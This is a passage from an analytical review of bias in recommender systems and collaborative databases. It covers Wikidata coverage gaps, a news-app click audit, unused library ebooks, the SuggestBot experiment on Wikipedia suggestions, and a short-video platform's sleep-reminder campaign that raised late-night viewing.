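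*Geographic Biases are 'Born, not Made'* finds that most OpenStreetMap editors show similar geographic behaviour throughout their time on the project. The few who concentrate on rural and poorer areas also tend to leave sooner, so the map's bias can grow even if nobody changes their habits. A recommender could easily treat this consistency as a settled taste, but people may keep mapping the same area simply because they live there. Research on gender has been slow to develop these findings, and *A Deep Dive into OpenStreetMap Research Since its Inception (2008-2024)* (2026) still describes the subject as under-researched.

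### Comparing Wikidata with the outside world

Wikidata is a collaborative database that supplies facts to Wikipedia and many other sites. When Zhang and Terveen (2021) studied it in *Quantifying the Gap*, only about 22% of its entries on people were about women. They tried to establish whether Wikidata's editors had created this imbalance or reproduced an existing one. They examined 141,562 Americans born since 1950 and found that male-dominated sports made up a large part of the database. Men made up 99.8% of the American football players, and four sports accounted for nearly 46% of all entries on people born between 1986 and 1990.

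Zhang and Terveen then looked within five academic professions: chemistry, computer science, economics, psychology and sociology. They compared the share of women on Wikidata with the share in the American workforce and among winners of awards from the main professional societies. Women made up a smaller share on Wikidata than in the workforce, but their share on Wikidata did not differ significantly from their share among award winners. Female award winners were also not significantly less likely than male winners to have an entry. With only five professions, the comparison could have missed a modest difference.

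For these professions, Wikidata's editors seem to have added little to the existing imbalance. Their attention to sport is a better candidate for self-focus, and sport has a similarly large influence on the number of biographies on English Wikipedia. Zhang and Terveen only conjecture that self-focus explains this attention, because they had no data on who the editors were. Sport also receives heavy press coverage, which gives editors more sources. The award lists may themselves reflect discrimination within the professions.

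Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues (2025), in *Filling in the Blanks?*, reviewed 45 papers on Wikidata's gaps and classified the gaps partly by origin. They attribute the gender gap mainly to society and to Wikidata's sources, but think editors are more responsible for the gap in art. Western artists typically have four times as many recorded facts as other artists, and Western artworks have nine times as many. The reviewers do not think this fairly reflects the number of notable artists elsewhere. They also report that few editors work across the whole database, and that most keep to a few areas of interest and write mainly in their own language. Researchers have no standard way to measure the gaps, so studies are hard to compare.

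The most recent figures come from Kronk's (2026) *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, an audit of 6.5 million people on Wikidata in August 2026. Women made up 28.7% of those with a stated gender, but about 23% of all the people in the database. Because a fifth of the entries had no stated gender, it is unclear how much this improves on the earlier 22%. Western Europe and North America accounted for about 53% of recorded citizenships, compared with 14% of the world's population, although only 38% of entries recorded any citizenship.

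Kronk compares content with the world's population rather than with the interests of similar communities, so these figures measure a content gap, not self-focus as Hecht and Gergle define it. The distinction matters for Czech, which accounted for more than 7% of the statements about which languages people speak or write, although only about 0.15% of the world's population speaks it. An unusually active group of Czech editors could have produced this figure, but so could a single large import from a Czech library catalogue.

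## Tracing clicks back to how users reached the item

Only a record of where each statement came from would show why Czech is so common on Wikidata. Click data similarly needs to include how each user reached the item. One person opens a football story after going to the sports tab, while another taps it because it was the first headline on the screen. A recommender trained only on who clicked what can't distinguish these two clicks, even if the platform's logs contain the difference.

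Woojin Park of Korea University shows how to check for this in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, an October 2026 audit of a mobile news app. It covers 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 logged recommendations and 17,512 clicks from January to June 2026. The audit compares existing records from the app's normal operation and involves no experiment.

### Four records, each with its own gaps

Park distinguishes four kinds of record. Stated preferences are the news categories and sources users select in their profiles. Logged exposure is the ranked list of articles the recommender generated for a user on a given day. The entry route is the part of the app from which the user opened an article, such as a headline area or a category tab. The click shows only that the user opened the article, not that they read it.

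None of these records is complete. The app stored only the latest version of each profile, so if someone changed their interests in June, the audit compared their January clicks with their June interests. A logged list may never have appeared on the user's screen. Many users have one type of record but not another, so each comparison needs its own denominator.

| Comparison | What it covers |
|---|---|
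| Stated interests and clicks | 698 users with a profile and at least one usable click |
| Clicks and that day's recommendations | 11,440 clicks on days when the user had a logged list |
| Entry routes | 17,232 clicks that could be matched to an article |
| Variety of recommendations and clicks | 284 users with at least five clicks |
| The same, for a core group | 251 of them with fuller records |

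Members of the core group also had at least 20 recommended articles, clicks on two or more days and two or more stated interests. Park set these thresholds before looking at the results, so the group could not be chosen for giving the most striking answer.

### Stated interests and a chance baseline

For 77.22% of the 698 users, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests, but much of this agreement could arise by chance. When Park shuffled the profiles so that each user received someone else's interests, 61.54% of users still matched. When each user instead received a random set of interests of the same size, favouring the categories that many users select, 54.81% matched. The match rate with real profiles was therefore between 16 and 22 percentage points above chance.

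The baselines are probably high because a single category received 69% of all clicks. If many users also list that category as an interest, almost anyone's profile will seem to fit the clicks.

A stricter measure divides the number of categories that appear in both sets by the number that appear in either. Suppose a user states an interest in politics, sport, technology and health, but mostly clicks on politics, business and crime. One of the six categories appears in both sets, so the overlap is 0.17. The average in the audit was 0.228, compared with 0.161 and 0.137 for the two baselines.

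This measure penalises people who state many interests or have few clicks. It uses at most three clicked categories, so someone who states ten interests cannot score above 0.3, or above 0.1 after a single click. More than half of the 698 users had fewer than five clicks. Among those with at least five, the average overlap rises to 0.300. Some of the apparent mismatch between people's stated interests and their clicks is therefore due to a shortage of clicks.

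### Clicks and the day's recommendations

Of the 11,440 clicks on days with a logged list, 11.29% were on an article in that list. To estimate what this figure would be by chance, Park pooled all the articles that the app had recommended to anyone on the same day. If the pool held 200 articles and a user's list held 20, an article from the pool had a 10% chance of being in the list. Clicked articles from outside the pool were given a chance of zero. Averaged over all the clicks, the expected figure was 9.13%.

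The real lists did better by 2.16 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.64 to 4.37. Popularity may explain part of this difference, because listing the articles that the app recommended most often to other users would have captured 9.52% of the clicks. The top of the list did relatively better, with the first five places containing 4.99% of the clicked articles, about one and a half times the 3.41% expected.

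These figures do not measure how good the recommender is, since an excellent list that few people open would also contain few of users' clicks. They also don't establish that the recommendation came before the click, because the log gives only the date of each list. A user may have read an article in the morning and had it recommended later that day.

When Park looked for each clicked article in all of the user's lists over the six months, 14.37% of the 17,232 clicks matched. This can't be compared directly with the same-day figure, which is three points lower but excludes clicks on days without a list. As a share of all clicks, same-day matches come to about 7.5%, so the longer window nearly doubles the number of matches.

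Most clicks came from somewhere else in the app:

| Entry route | Share of clicks | Clicked article also in that day's list |
|---|---|---|
| Headline areas | 65.4% | 10.05% |
| Category tabs | 14.0% | 17.93% |
| Home page or feed | 9.3% | 12.19% |
| Newsroom pages | 7.0% | 9.05% |
| Article pages | 4.1% | 8.10% |

An article can appear in a user's list and in the headlines on the same day. If clicks on days with lists were split among the entry routes roughly as all clicks were, more than half of the matches came through headline areas, and not all of those can be attributed to the recommender.

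The entry route also affects what a click reveals about taste. Users who open a category tab have already chosen a subject, while users of a headline area choose from whatever is there. The audit's results fit this: on average, profiles gave 19.5% of their weight to the category that users clicked most through category tabs, compared with 12.2% for headline areas. Some of this gap may arise because different people favour different routes, but it is still a reason to keep the route in the training data.

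*Yambda-5B* (Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues, 2025) contains about 4.65 billion listens by a million users of Yandex's music service, each labelled to show whether the user found the track independently or through a recommendation. Recommendations accounted for 48.74% of the listens, so nearly half of the data depends on what the recommender selected. Users gave about 22 likes for every 1,000 independent listens and 17 for every 1,000 recommended ones. However, the label describes only the last step in how a user reached a track. Someone who searches for a song that the service recommended a week earlier would presumably count as having found it independently.

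### Why a few clicks look less varied than many recommendations

In the news app, the largest category made up 37% of recommendations but 69% of clicks. Most people receive far more recommendations than they click, and an operator has to allow for this before concluding that the app offers variety and users reject it.

Park measures variety in two ways. Entropy measures how evenly a set of articles is spread over categories. In the scaled version used here, it is 0 if all the articles are in one category and 1 if every category present appears equally often. The concentration index, also called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of the categories' shares, so a higher value means less variety. If half of a user's clicks are on politics, 30% on sport and 20% on business, the index is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. This is the probability that two clicks picked at random are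 in the same category, if the same click can be picked twice.

Both measures depend on how many articles are counted. A person who has clicked once has an entropy of 0, however broad their tastes. Five articles picked at random from five equally common categories have an average concentration index of 0.36, although the true value is 0.2.

*How Random are Online Social Interactions?* (2012) gives an approximate formula for how far a small sample understates entropy, before any scaling:

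shortfall in bits ≈ (M − 1) / (2N ln 2)

Here M is the number of categories and N the number of observations. With ten categories, the maximum entropy is 3.32 bits, and the shortfall is about 0.32 bits for 20 clicks and 0.03 bits for 200 recommendations. A user whose tastes matched the recommendations perfectly would therefore still appear to have narrower interests than the recommendations reflect. The approximation is poor for histories of a few clicks, which are common in the news app.

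Park instead used count matching. For each user, Park randomly drew as many of their recommendations as they had clicks, measured the variety of the sample, and repeated this 300 times. If a user had six clicks, Park compared those clicks with samples of six recommendations.

Without matching, the average entropy of recommendations was 0.288 higher than that of clicks. With matching, the gap was 0.032 among the 284 users with at least five clicks and 0.010 among those with at least ten. The drop is not entirely due to matching, because the 0.288 also includes users with fewer than five clicks. Calculating the unmatched gap for the same 284 users would show how much matching contributes.

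The concentration gap was more persistent. In the core group, the index for clicks was still 0.082 higher than for recommendations after matching (confidence interval 0.064 to 0.101). This means that two random clicks by the same user were about eight percentage points more likely to share a category than two of the matched recommendations.

The two measures can disagree because the scaled entropy does not account for how many categories are missing. Suppose three of a user's five clicks are on politics and two are on sport, while five matched recommendations come from five different categories. The scaled entropies are almost the same, at 0.97 and 1, but the concentration indices are 0.52 and 0.2. An auditor who reported only entropy could miss the difference in the range of subjects.

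This remaining gap doesn't show that users want less variety than the recommender offers. If the headline areas mostly carried one kind of news, clicks there would concentrate on it whatever people's tastes. Checking this would require a log of what the headline areas displayed. A single comparison over six months also can't show whether variety falls as the recommender retrains on its own results.

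### Unused ebooks

A library deciding which ebooks to keep faces a larger version of the denominator problem. Hacettepe University is not unusual in having many unused titles. Veenstra and Muñoz-Arias collect similar figures from three American libraries, though the periods and collections differ too much for a direct comparison. At one, 88% of 73,148 ebooks had no recorded use over 17 months, compared with 73% of printed books. At Stony Brook University, 89% of 3,186 titles went unused in a year, while the other 361 were downloaded 6,810 times. At the University of Oklahoma, 39% of 3,781 titles went unused.

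Such studies usually divide the number of titles used by the number available. To learn about demand, a library would need to divide by the number that at least one reader had noticed, which nobody knows. The standard reports that publishers send to libraries, which follow a code called COUNTER, record only readers' interactions with titles, so they don't show when a book appears in search results but nobody clicks on it. A book that nobody opened may be missing from the report instead of appearing with a zero.

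Some indirect evidence suggests that exposure is low. In a 2021 survey of American academics that Veenstra and Muñoz-Arias cite, only 14% most often began looking for scholarly material on their library's website or catalogue. WorldCat Discovery, a major catalogue, lets readers browse the books shelved near a given book, but this feature includes only physical items. Readers can easily find an ebook if they know its title, but they have few ways to come across one they have never heard of.

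Veenstra and Muñoz-Arias break the path to use into four steps:

P(displayed) × P(noticed | displayed) × P(selected | noticed) × P(used | selected)

The first two steps make up discovery within the catalogue. The proposed display log would record only the first step, but that would be enough to improve renewal decisions, because a book that appeared in 500 result lists without being clicked is a better candidate for removal than one that never appeared. The search accompanying this proposal found no study that separates these steps for a library's ebooks, though it was not exhaustive.

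Missing usage data can also be counted as zero use. In one trial, librarians printed the covers of 53 ebooks and placed them among the printed books. Two of the eleven platforms that supplied the ebooks provided no figures for individual titles, so the researchers had to count those ebooks as unused. By that count, seven of the 53 (13.2%) were used, compared with about 10.8% of the library's business ebooks overall. The trial was too small to show whether the display increased use.

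Newly bought ebooks suffer most if a library ranks its search results by past use, because they start with no history.

### Discovery outside the log

A platform could log every display and still miss much of how people discover things. *Why We Read Wikipedia* (Singer, Lemmerich and colleagues, 2017) reports a March 2016 survey that asked 29,372 readers of English Wikipedia why they were reading a particular article. About 30% said the topic had come up in the media, 22% in a conversation and 16% through work or school, and they could give more than one reason. Someone who hears about a chemist on the radio and looks her up appears in the server log as a visitor from a search engine, with no record of the radio programme.

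The people surveyed were readers, and editors may find articles in other ways, but the method would work for editors too. Singer and colleagues linked each answer to the visit during which the person gave it. A platform could do the same with a small sample of users to learn what its records of entry routes leave out.

The platform's records of its own recommendations can also be wrong. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026) reports a discrepancy of about 30% between the recommendations Spotify's servers sent and those the app displayed, because of delays and differences in how the app draws the screen.

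### Clicks that would have happened anyway

A click on a recommendation doesn't show that the recommendation made a difference. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, gives three reasons why people watch recommended titles more, and a raw click rate combines them all. The recommender picks people who were already likely to watch the title, any title gains from being on the screen, and the people picked respond more strongly to seeing it there than others would.

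The first reason can account for most of the clicks. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, give the example of someone who shops for winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat, but might have searched for a hat anyway. To estimate how often this happens, the researchers looked for days when a product suddenly attracted many more visitors while direct visits to the products recommended beside it stayed steady. The steady visits suggest that the newcomers had no separate interest in the recommended products, so the recommendations probably caused any extra clicks on them.

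They found more than 4,000 such cases. About 3% of the extra visitors clicked on a recommendation, around a quarter of the usual rate. At least 75% of ordinary clicks on these recommendations would therefore probably have happened without them. The 75% figure may be too high, because requiring steady demand tends to select less interesting recommendations. It also comes from popular products and one kind of recommendation, "Customers who bought this also bought".

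Spotify has more direct evidence, because it randomly withholds a small share of its recommendations and records whether people play the music or podcast anyway. Vlontzos and colleagues used these data to stop recommending items to people who were likely to find them on their own. This removed 7.1% of recommendations with no statistically significant change in how long people listened to recommended content. The researchers conclude that about 93% of the recommendations reached people who would not otherwise have discovered the item. The test doesn't support a figure that high, because a stricter rule might have removed more recommendations without any loss.

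The Amazon and Spotify percentages are not directly comparable, since one counts clicks and the other counts recommendations displayed. In addition, shoppers often know what they want, while Spotify's home screen is one of the few places where a listener might learn of an unfamiliar artist's new album. In both cases, the evidence covers only items the recommender offered, so it can't show how people would respond to those it left out.

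## Testing whether users would choose items they had not found

The most direct way to learn whether users would choose the items a recommender left out is to show them some. If users avoid a kind of item because they dislike it, they will also ignore it when it is suggested, but if they had merely not come across it, some will accept it. Houtti and colleagues ran this test on SuggestBot in 2022, after checking how editors had responded to its ordinary suggestions.

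### How editors treated ordinary suggestions

The first of the two studies by Houtti and colleagues used 2021 records of editors who made at least 100 edits that year. It excluded any suggestion whose recipient edited nothing in the next 30 days, because someone who has stopped editing hasn't turned an article down. This left 82,650 suggestions to 375 editors. A suggestion counted as successful if the editor changed the article within 30 days.

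The researchers used a regression model to estimate how much each feature of a suggestion raises or lowers the odds of an edit. The model gives each editor their own baseline rate, so differences in activity don't distort the comparison. After adjusting for the kind of task, the age of the editor's account and the article's quality, biographies of women had a coefficient of 0.39 relative to biographies of men. The coefficient is on a logarithmic scale, so it multiplies the odds of an edit by e^0.39, or about 1.48. If editors edited 2% of the biographies of men that SuggestBot sent them, the model would predict about 2.9% for biographies of women.

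The t-statistic of 3.31 implies a 95% range of about 1.17 to 1.86 for this odds ratio, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Articles about the Global South and articles about important topics did slightly worse than the alternatives, with odds ratios of 0.89 and 0.88, but chance could easily explain both results.

SuggestBot used the same method to rank all these articles, so if editors take up suggestions of one kind more often than another, the ranking probably undervalues that kind. But the difference could also arise because someone who writes mainly about women receives more women's biographies and edits more of them. The model accounts for how active that editor is in general, but not for their interest in a particular subject.

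The team considered adding a measure of each editor's past preferences but could not define one. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Recommendation Equity*, a page of working notes on Wikimedia's public project tracker, gives the example of an editor whose biographies are 40% women and 60% men. That share may reflect a preference for biographies of women, since they made up fewer than a fifth of the biographies on English Wikipedia at the time. It may also reflect no preference, if the editor works on a topic that includes many women. If the topic is sport, where men predominate, the preference may be strong.

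A second page of notes, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Recommendation Equity* on best practices, recommends comparing the content at each stage of a recommender, from everything on the site to what the system selects, what editors see and what they edit. In the last four months of 2021, less than a fifth of the biographies on English Wikipedia were about women, compared with 23.0% of those that SuggestBot suggested and 30.0% of the suggested ones that editors took up. SuggestBot therefore offered a larger share of women than Wikipedia contained, although the articles tagged as needing work may include more women than the site as a whole. Editors were willing to take a larger share than SuggestBot offered.

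### Replacing suggestions at random

The 2021 records cover only articles that ranked highly enough for SuggestBot to suggest them. Raising the share of women's biographies requires suggesting articles further down the ranking, which fit the editor less well. The second study tested the effect of doing this.

SuggestBot fills each place in a set with the highest-ranked article that passes its filters. From September to December 2022, the researchers changed this rule for a random 55% of places. In about half of these, the article also had to belong to one of three under-represented categories: biographies of women and of transgender and non-binary people, articles about the Global South, and articles on important topics, which meant those in any of 11 Wikipedia projects on subjects such as medicine, education and climate change. The team deliberately kept the rule simple, having first tried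 a subtler re-ranking algorithm that had very little effect on the suggestions, according to the project's work log, Wikimedia Phabricator's *SuggestBot Experimentation*.

A woman's biography chosen in this way differs from an ordinary suggestion both in its subject and in how well it fits the editor. If editors ignore it, either difference could be the reason. To separate the two, the researchers filled the remaining altered places with reduced-relevance controls. To choose each control, SuggestBot found the highest-ranked article in the category, skipped it, and took the next article in the ranking that was outside the category.

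Suppose the article that would normally fill a slot is ranked 300th on the list, and the first suitable biography of a woman is ranked 700th. The treatment would suggest that biography. The control might suggest the article ranked 705th, about a man or not about a person. The two articles would fit the editor about equally badly and differ mainly in subject.

SuggestBot combines three algorithms that don't share a scale of relevance, so the researchers checked the match by counting how many candidates SuggestBot skipped before each suggestion.

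| Group | Suggestions | Candidates passed over, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 19,805 | 461 |
| Women's biographies | 3,781 | 865 |
| Control for women's biographies | 3,533 | 834 |
| Global South | 3,284 | 697 |
| Control for Global South | 3,181 | 675 |
| Important topics | 3,361 | 789 |
| Control for important topics | 3,045 | 750 |

Each control group is within about 5% of its treatment group on this measure, so the difference in uptake between the two estimates the effect of the subject alone. The difference in uptake between a treatment group and the unchanged suggestions also includes the effect of the loss of fit, so it estimates how much uptake an operator would lose by changing the mix.

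The final data cover 39,990 suggestions to 281 editors. Each set of suggestions came with a message that described the experiment and let editors opt out, but did not identify the altered suggestions. One editor opted out.

If an editor's list contained no suitable article, SuggestBot made its ordinary choice, and the researchers counted the suggestion as unchanged. This left the Global South and important-topics groups about a tenth smaller than planned. The treatment groups therefore under-represent editors whose lists contained no suitable articles, and it would have been especially useful to know whether those editors would choose one.

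### What the editors took up

Editors acted on 599 of the suggestions (1.5%) and made 1,090 edits to those articles. About 68% of the edits changed templates, which include the tags that mark an article as needing work, and 32% changed the article's text. Much of the work was probably minor repair, so the results may not apply to larger jobs such as writing a new biography.

Uptake in the same months had been 1.9% in 2020 and 2.0% in 2021. The altered suggestions could have put editors off the whole set, and a comparison within the experiment would not detect this. Houtti and colleagues instead attribute the fall to a general decline in editing after the early pandemic. August uptake fell by a quarter, from 1.6% in 2021 to 1.2% in 2022, even though almost all of the month came before the launch on 29 August. Uptake in the later months fell by the same proportion, which supports their explanation.

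The experiment raised women's share of the biographies editors worked on by about ten percentage points, and the other two categories also gained.

| Category | Share of suggestions, 2021 and 2022 | Share of edited suggestions, 2021 and 2022 | Relative uptake, 2021 and 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, among biographies | 23.0%, 41.7% | 30.0%, 40.5% | 1.4, 0.95 |
| Global South, among articles tied to one region | 27.7%, 30.9% | 22.3%, 29.3% | 0.75, 0.93 |
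| Important topics, among all articles | 9.7%, 16.0% | 7.5%, 11.4% | 0.75, 0.68 |

The last column is calculated from the other two and compares each category's odds of an edit with those of the alternatives. In 2021 the ratio of women to men was 23.0 / 77.0 = 0.299 among suggested biographies and 30.0 / 70.0 = 0.429 among edited ones. Dividing the second by the first gives about 1.4. Uptake was so low that the odds of an edit and the rate of editing are practically the same. In 2022 the two ratios were 0.715 and 0.681, which gives 0.95.

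The women's biographies therefore lost the advantage they had in 2021. If it had lasted, women would have made up about 51% of the edited biographies in 2022 instead of the actual 40.5%. The most likely reason is that the experiment added women's biographies from further down the ranking, which lowered their average fit. An operator who increases a category's share of the suggestions should expect a smaller increase in its share of the edits, even if users have nothing against the subject.

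The figures for the Global South are harder to explain. Its share of suggestions rose by only three percentage points, but its share of edited suggestions rose by seven. At the 2021 rate of uptake, the extra suggestions would have raised its share of edited suggestions to about 25%, so most of the increase must have another cause, possibly chance. India accounted for about a fifth of the edited articles about the Global South.

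The results also can't be extended to everyone in the first category. The experiment included 56 suggested biographies of transgender and non-binary people, and editors took up none of them. At an uptake of 1.5%, editors would take up none of 56 suggestions about 43% of the time by chance, so this isn't evidence that they were reluctant.

### How large a fall the experiment could have missed

Houtti and colleagues found no significant difference between any treatment group and either its control or the unchanged suggestions. They call these null results "an exciting outcome", because they had expected a significant drop if editors were averse to the articles. How reassuring the results are depends on how small a drop the experiment could detect.

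The published figures are enough to work this out. For women's biographies compared with unchanged suggestions, the coefficient was -0.12 and its t-statistic was -0.80. Dividing one by the other gives a standard error of 0.15, and the 95% range is:

-0.12 ± 1.96 × 0.15 = -0.41 to 0.17

Converted from logarithms, this is an odds ratio between about 0.66 and 1.19. The data are compatible with editors having a third lower odds of taking up the women's biographies, or almost a fifth higher. The same calculation gives the other ranges in this table, except for one comparison where the published figures are too heavily rounded to give a useful range.

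| Treatment group | Odds ratio against unchanged suggestions | Odds ratio against control |
|---|---|---|
| Women's biographies | 0.89 (0.66 to 1.19) | 1.31 (0.89 to 1.93) |
| Global South | 0.89 (0.64 to 1.23) | 1.02 |
| Important topics | 0.88 (0.69 to 1.12) | 1.39 (0.87 to 2.23) |

An experiment with a standard error of 0.15 has an 80% chance of detecting a fall only if it is about a third or more. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, the team had expected small effects and judged it "relatively trivial" to collect enough data. To have the same chance of detecting a 10% fall, the researchers would have needed about 16 times as much data, or more than 600,000 suggestions, which SuggestBot would take roughly five years to send.

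The experiment does rule out strong aversion among editors on average. The imaginary Editor B was a ninth as likely to edit a woman's biography as a man's, and a group of such editors would fall far outside the range. But the experiment doesn't rule out a mixed group. If a quarter of the editors never touched women's biographies and the rest treated them like anything else, the overall odds ratio would be about 0.75. Editors received an average of about 13 suggestions from the women's group, and at most one editor in five took up any of them, so the data can't show which editors avoid women's biographies.

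The point estimates suggest that fit still matters. Dividing the first column of the table by the second gives a rough comparison of the controls with the unchanged suggestions. The ratio is 0.68 for the women's controls, 0.63 for the important-topics controls and 0.87 for the Global South controls. Going further down the ranking seems to have reduced uptake by about 13% to 37%, and a slight preference for the under-represented subjects made up part of the loss. Edit history helps predict what people will edit, but not so reliably that an operator has to follow it exactly.

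This loss could be larger for other recommenders. SuggestBot's ordinary suggestions already come from well down its ranking, so moving from the 461st candidate to the 865th may lose less than moving from the tenth to the 400th. Houtti and colleagues acknowledge that SuggestBot dates from 2007 and that a recommender with more accurate personalisation might lose more.

The SuggestBot experiment also did not establish that editors had never come across the suggested articles, or that they would not have edited them anyway. To establish this, it would have needed a group of comparable articles that SuggestBot suggested to nobody. Wulczyn and colleagues had such a group in their test on French Wikipedia. The article creation rates in that test imply that pointing articles out produced a little over a third of the total gain, and matching them to the editor's interests produced the rest.

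Suggested Edits, another Wikimedia recommender, comes closer to a test without personalisation because it chooses tasks largely at random. It offers people small tasks, including work on images. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Measure equity impact of current recommender systems* reports that the gender associated with the content did not seem to affect whether people made the edit, and that the same was broadly true of geography. The edits still improved content about men more than content about women, because the random selection reproduced the existing imbalance. The tasks are smaller than SuggestBot's and the analysis is observational, but the result is consistent with the SuggestBot evidence.

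Wikimedia's evidence is less consistent on geography. Wikimedia Phabricator advises that prompting editors works better for gender than for geography, because people are more likely to edit what they know, and much of this knowledge is local. Someone who has never visited Lagos may be willing to improve an article about it but lack the sources or the language to do so. A suggestion helps such an editor find the article but does not remove these other obstacles.

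The SuggestBot study measured whether editors took up the new suggestions, but not whether those edits changed what SuggestBot suggested to them later. Any such change would probably have been small, because the average editor took up about two suggestions of any kind during the experiment.

### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

A video app collects far more data on each user. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. Each day, the average user receives about 400 videos, watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds and spends 1.8 hours on the app.

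To discourage late-night viewing, the platform asked 28 celebrities to record clips of under 30 seconds telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it promoted these clips to a random 10% of its users by adding a fixed bonus to each clip's ranking score between 1 and 5 a.m. The bonus made a clip more likely to reach a user's feed but did not guarantee it, and it stopped once the user had received one clip.

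Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the promoted group with 100,000 control users, all active on the first day. A reminder reached 18.48% of the promoted group and 2.26% of the control group. During the campaign, the promoted group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18% higher. Time spent on live streams did not change, as expected from the design, because a separate system selects live streams.

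Most users in these averages never received a reminder. If the campaign affected people only through the reminders, the increase among those who received one was much larger. Luo and colleagues estimate that it raised their late-night use by about 93% and their total use by 13.5%.

Late-night use was still 6.9% higher in the week after the campaign and 3.6% higher in the eighth week. The increase in total use was smaller and less certain. It stayed between 0.8% and 1.0% for six weeks, was statistically significant at the 5% level in three of them, and then faded.

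Some people may have responded as the platform intended. Among users who had not been on the app at night during the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2.4% lower in the promoted group than in the control group, though this difference was only marginally significant. The increase came from people who were already using the app at night.

### Why the effect might have lasted

Luo and colleagues think the platform had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to learn that they wanted more. The recommender estimated that these users had little interest in the category, so it showed them little of it, which gave them few chances to prove the estimate wrong. The campaign broke this cycle by showing some of them a celebrity clip, and the recommender learned from their response. The recommender's low estimate was the same mistake as treating Editor A's undiscovered biographies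 as unwanted.

Their model makes the argument precise. Let θ be the share of celebrity content that would suit a user best, and m₀ the system's current estimate of it. The system sets the user's share equal to m₀. New data produce a signal s of the user's true taste, and the system combines it with the old estimate:

new estimate = (1 − ω)m₀ + ωs

The weight ω is higher when the data are more informative. The system changes its recommendations only if the new estimate differs from the old one by more than a threshold, because retraining has costs. Luo and colleagues call the range below this threshold the "inaction zone".

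Suppose the user's ideal share is 60%, the system's estimate is 20% and the threshold is 10 percentage points. Ordinary behaviour contains little information about a category that the user rarely sees, so it might get a weight of 0.1. The estimate would then rise to 24%, which is within the inaction zone, so the feed would not change. If the campaign's data were informative enough to get a weight of 0.5, the estimate would rise to 40% and the system would change the feed. The new feed would persist after the campaign ended.

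Feeds changed as this account predicts. Categories that often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the experiment gained a larger share of recommendations, and most unrelated categories lost share. The share of games in recommendations was 3.9% higher for the promoted group than for the control group, and the share of books was 2.4% lower. Both differences lasted through the following eight weeks.

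An obvious rival explanation is that the clips worked as advertisements, making viewers keener on celebrities and related subjects. To test this, Luo and colleagues split viewing into two parts:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos played

The last term rose in almost every category, and the rise had no significant relationship to celebrity content. If the clips had changed people's tastes, it should have risen most for subjects related to celebrities. The researchers conclude that the system had also become better at choosing videos within each category. They accept that the clips may instead have made people like the app more in general, but the lack of any effect on live streams counts against this.

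Several details fit the learning account less well. Celebrity entertainment itself gained little, making up about 2.06% of the promoted group's recommendations during the campaign, compared with 2.03% of the control group's, and the difference was even smaller afterwards. The model also predicts that the effect should depend on how much celebrity content a user received beforehand. Luo and colleagues divided users into five groups by this measure and found the largest increases in the second and third, but none of the differences between groups was statistically significant.

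The size of the effect is also hard to explain. The researchers describe the campaign as altering at most one in 400 of a user's daily recommendations. But the bonus applied only until the first clip appeared, so it changed at most one of the roughly 3,200 recommendations each user received during the campaign. It would be surprising if a system learned enough from one response to a short clip to nearly double someone's late-night use. It could learn more by pooling responses from everyone in the promoted group, but that would also affect the control group's feeds and reduce the difference between the groups.

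The extra viewing could also have changed the feed. The platform's ranking depends partly on the time of day, so the videos it recommends at 2 a.m. may differ from those at noon. If the clip kept people on the app for some other reason, more of their daily viewing would happen at night, and the mix of categories would shift without the system learning anything new about them. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would help separate these explanations.

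Random assignment makes it very likely that the campaign increased late-night use. The explanation for the increase is less certain, because Luo and colleagues could not directly observe the system's estimates of users' tastes. The result is still useful to anyone testing unfamiliar items, because a recommender that learns from behaviour also learns from the test. The test's effects can therefore continue after it ends and may differ from those of the first week.

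### When people accept something that does not serve them

If the learning account is right, the campaign revealed a real demand that the recommender had missed. It is far from clear that meeting this demand was good for users. The platform ran the campaign partly because late-night viewing can make people lose sleep, but it also earns money from advertising and sales that depend on how long users spend on the app. Luo and colleagues measured use but not sleep or wellbeing, and they leave open how the campaign affected users' welfare.

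Accepting an item shows that a person was willing to act on it at that moment, but not that they would be glad they did or would ask for more. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) points out that social media users often engage with posts they do not endorse. An experiment that measures only uptake would count these posts as successful recommendations.

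*Toxic content and user engagement on social media* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly hid toxic posts from people on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. The participants spent less time on the sites and saw fewer advertisements. An experiment that showed people more toxic posts would therefore seem to reveal unmet demand for them. But a separate survey experiment suggested that toxicity attracts attention by arousing curiosity, and that higher engagement does not necessarily mean greater welfare.

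What people say they want can differ from what their behaviour suggests. CloudResearch's *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* summarises a survey of Twitter users about posts from the site's algorithm and from a chronological feed. They slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but were less likely to prefer its political posts. The gap between behaviour and stated wishes may therefore be much wider for some subjects than for others, and an average across all of a platform's content can hide it.

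In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) more generally question the usual justification for recommenders, which is that they estimate people's preferences and that satisfying those preferences makes people better off. Removing discovery bias corrects a mistaken estimate, but it doesn't establish that satisfying the estimated preferences benefits people. A recommender that more accurately predicts what someone will watch at 3 a.m. could leave them worse off.

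The concern is weaker for SuggestBot because editing an article takes more effort than watching the next video, and it mainly benefits Wikipedia's readers. Editors have also argued publicly for better coverage of women, so accepting these suggestions fits aims they have already stated. But a few edits to a template are weak evidence of what someone finds worthwhile, and the researchers did not ask the editors. The team planned surveys and interviews as its next project. Asking editors whether they had known about an article and whether they would like more like it would provide evidence about discovery and preference that a count of edits can't.

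## Working out whether retraining will enlarge the skew

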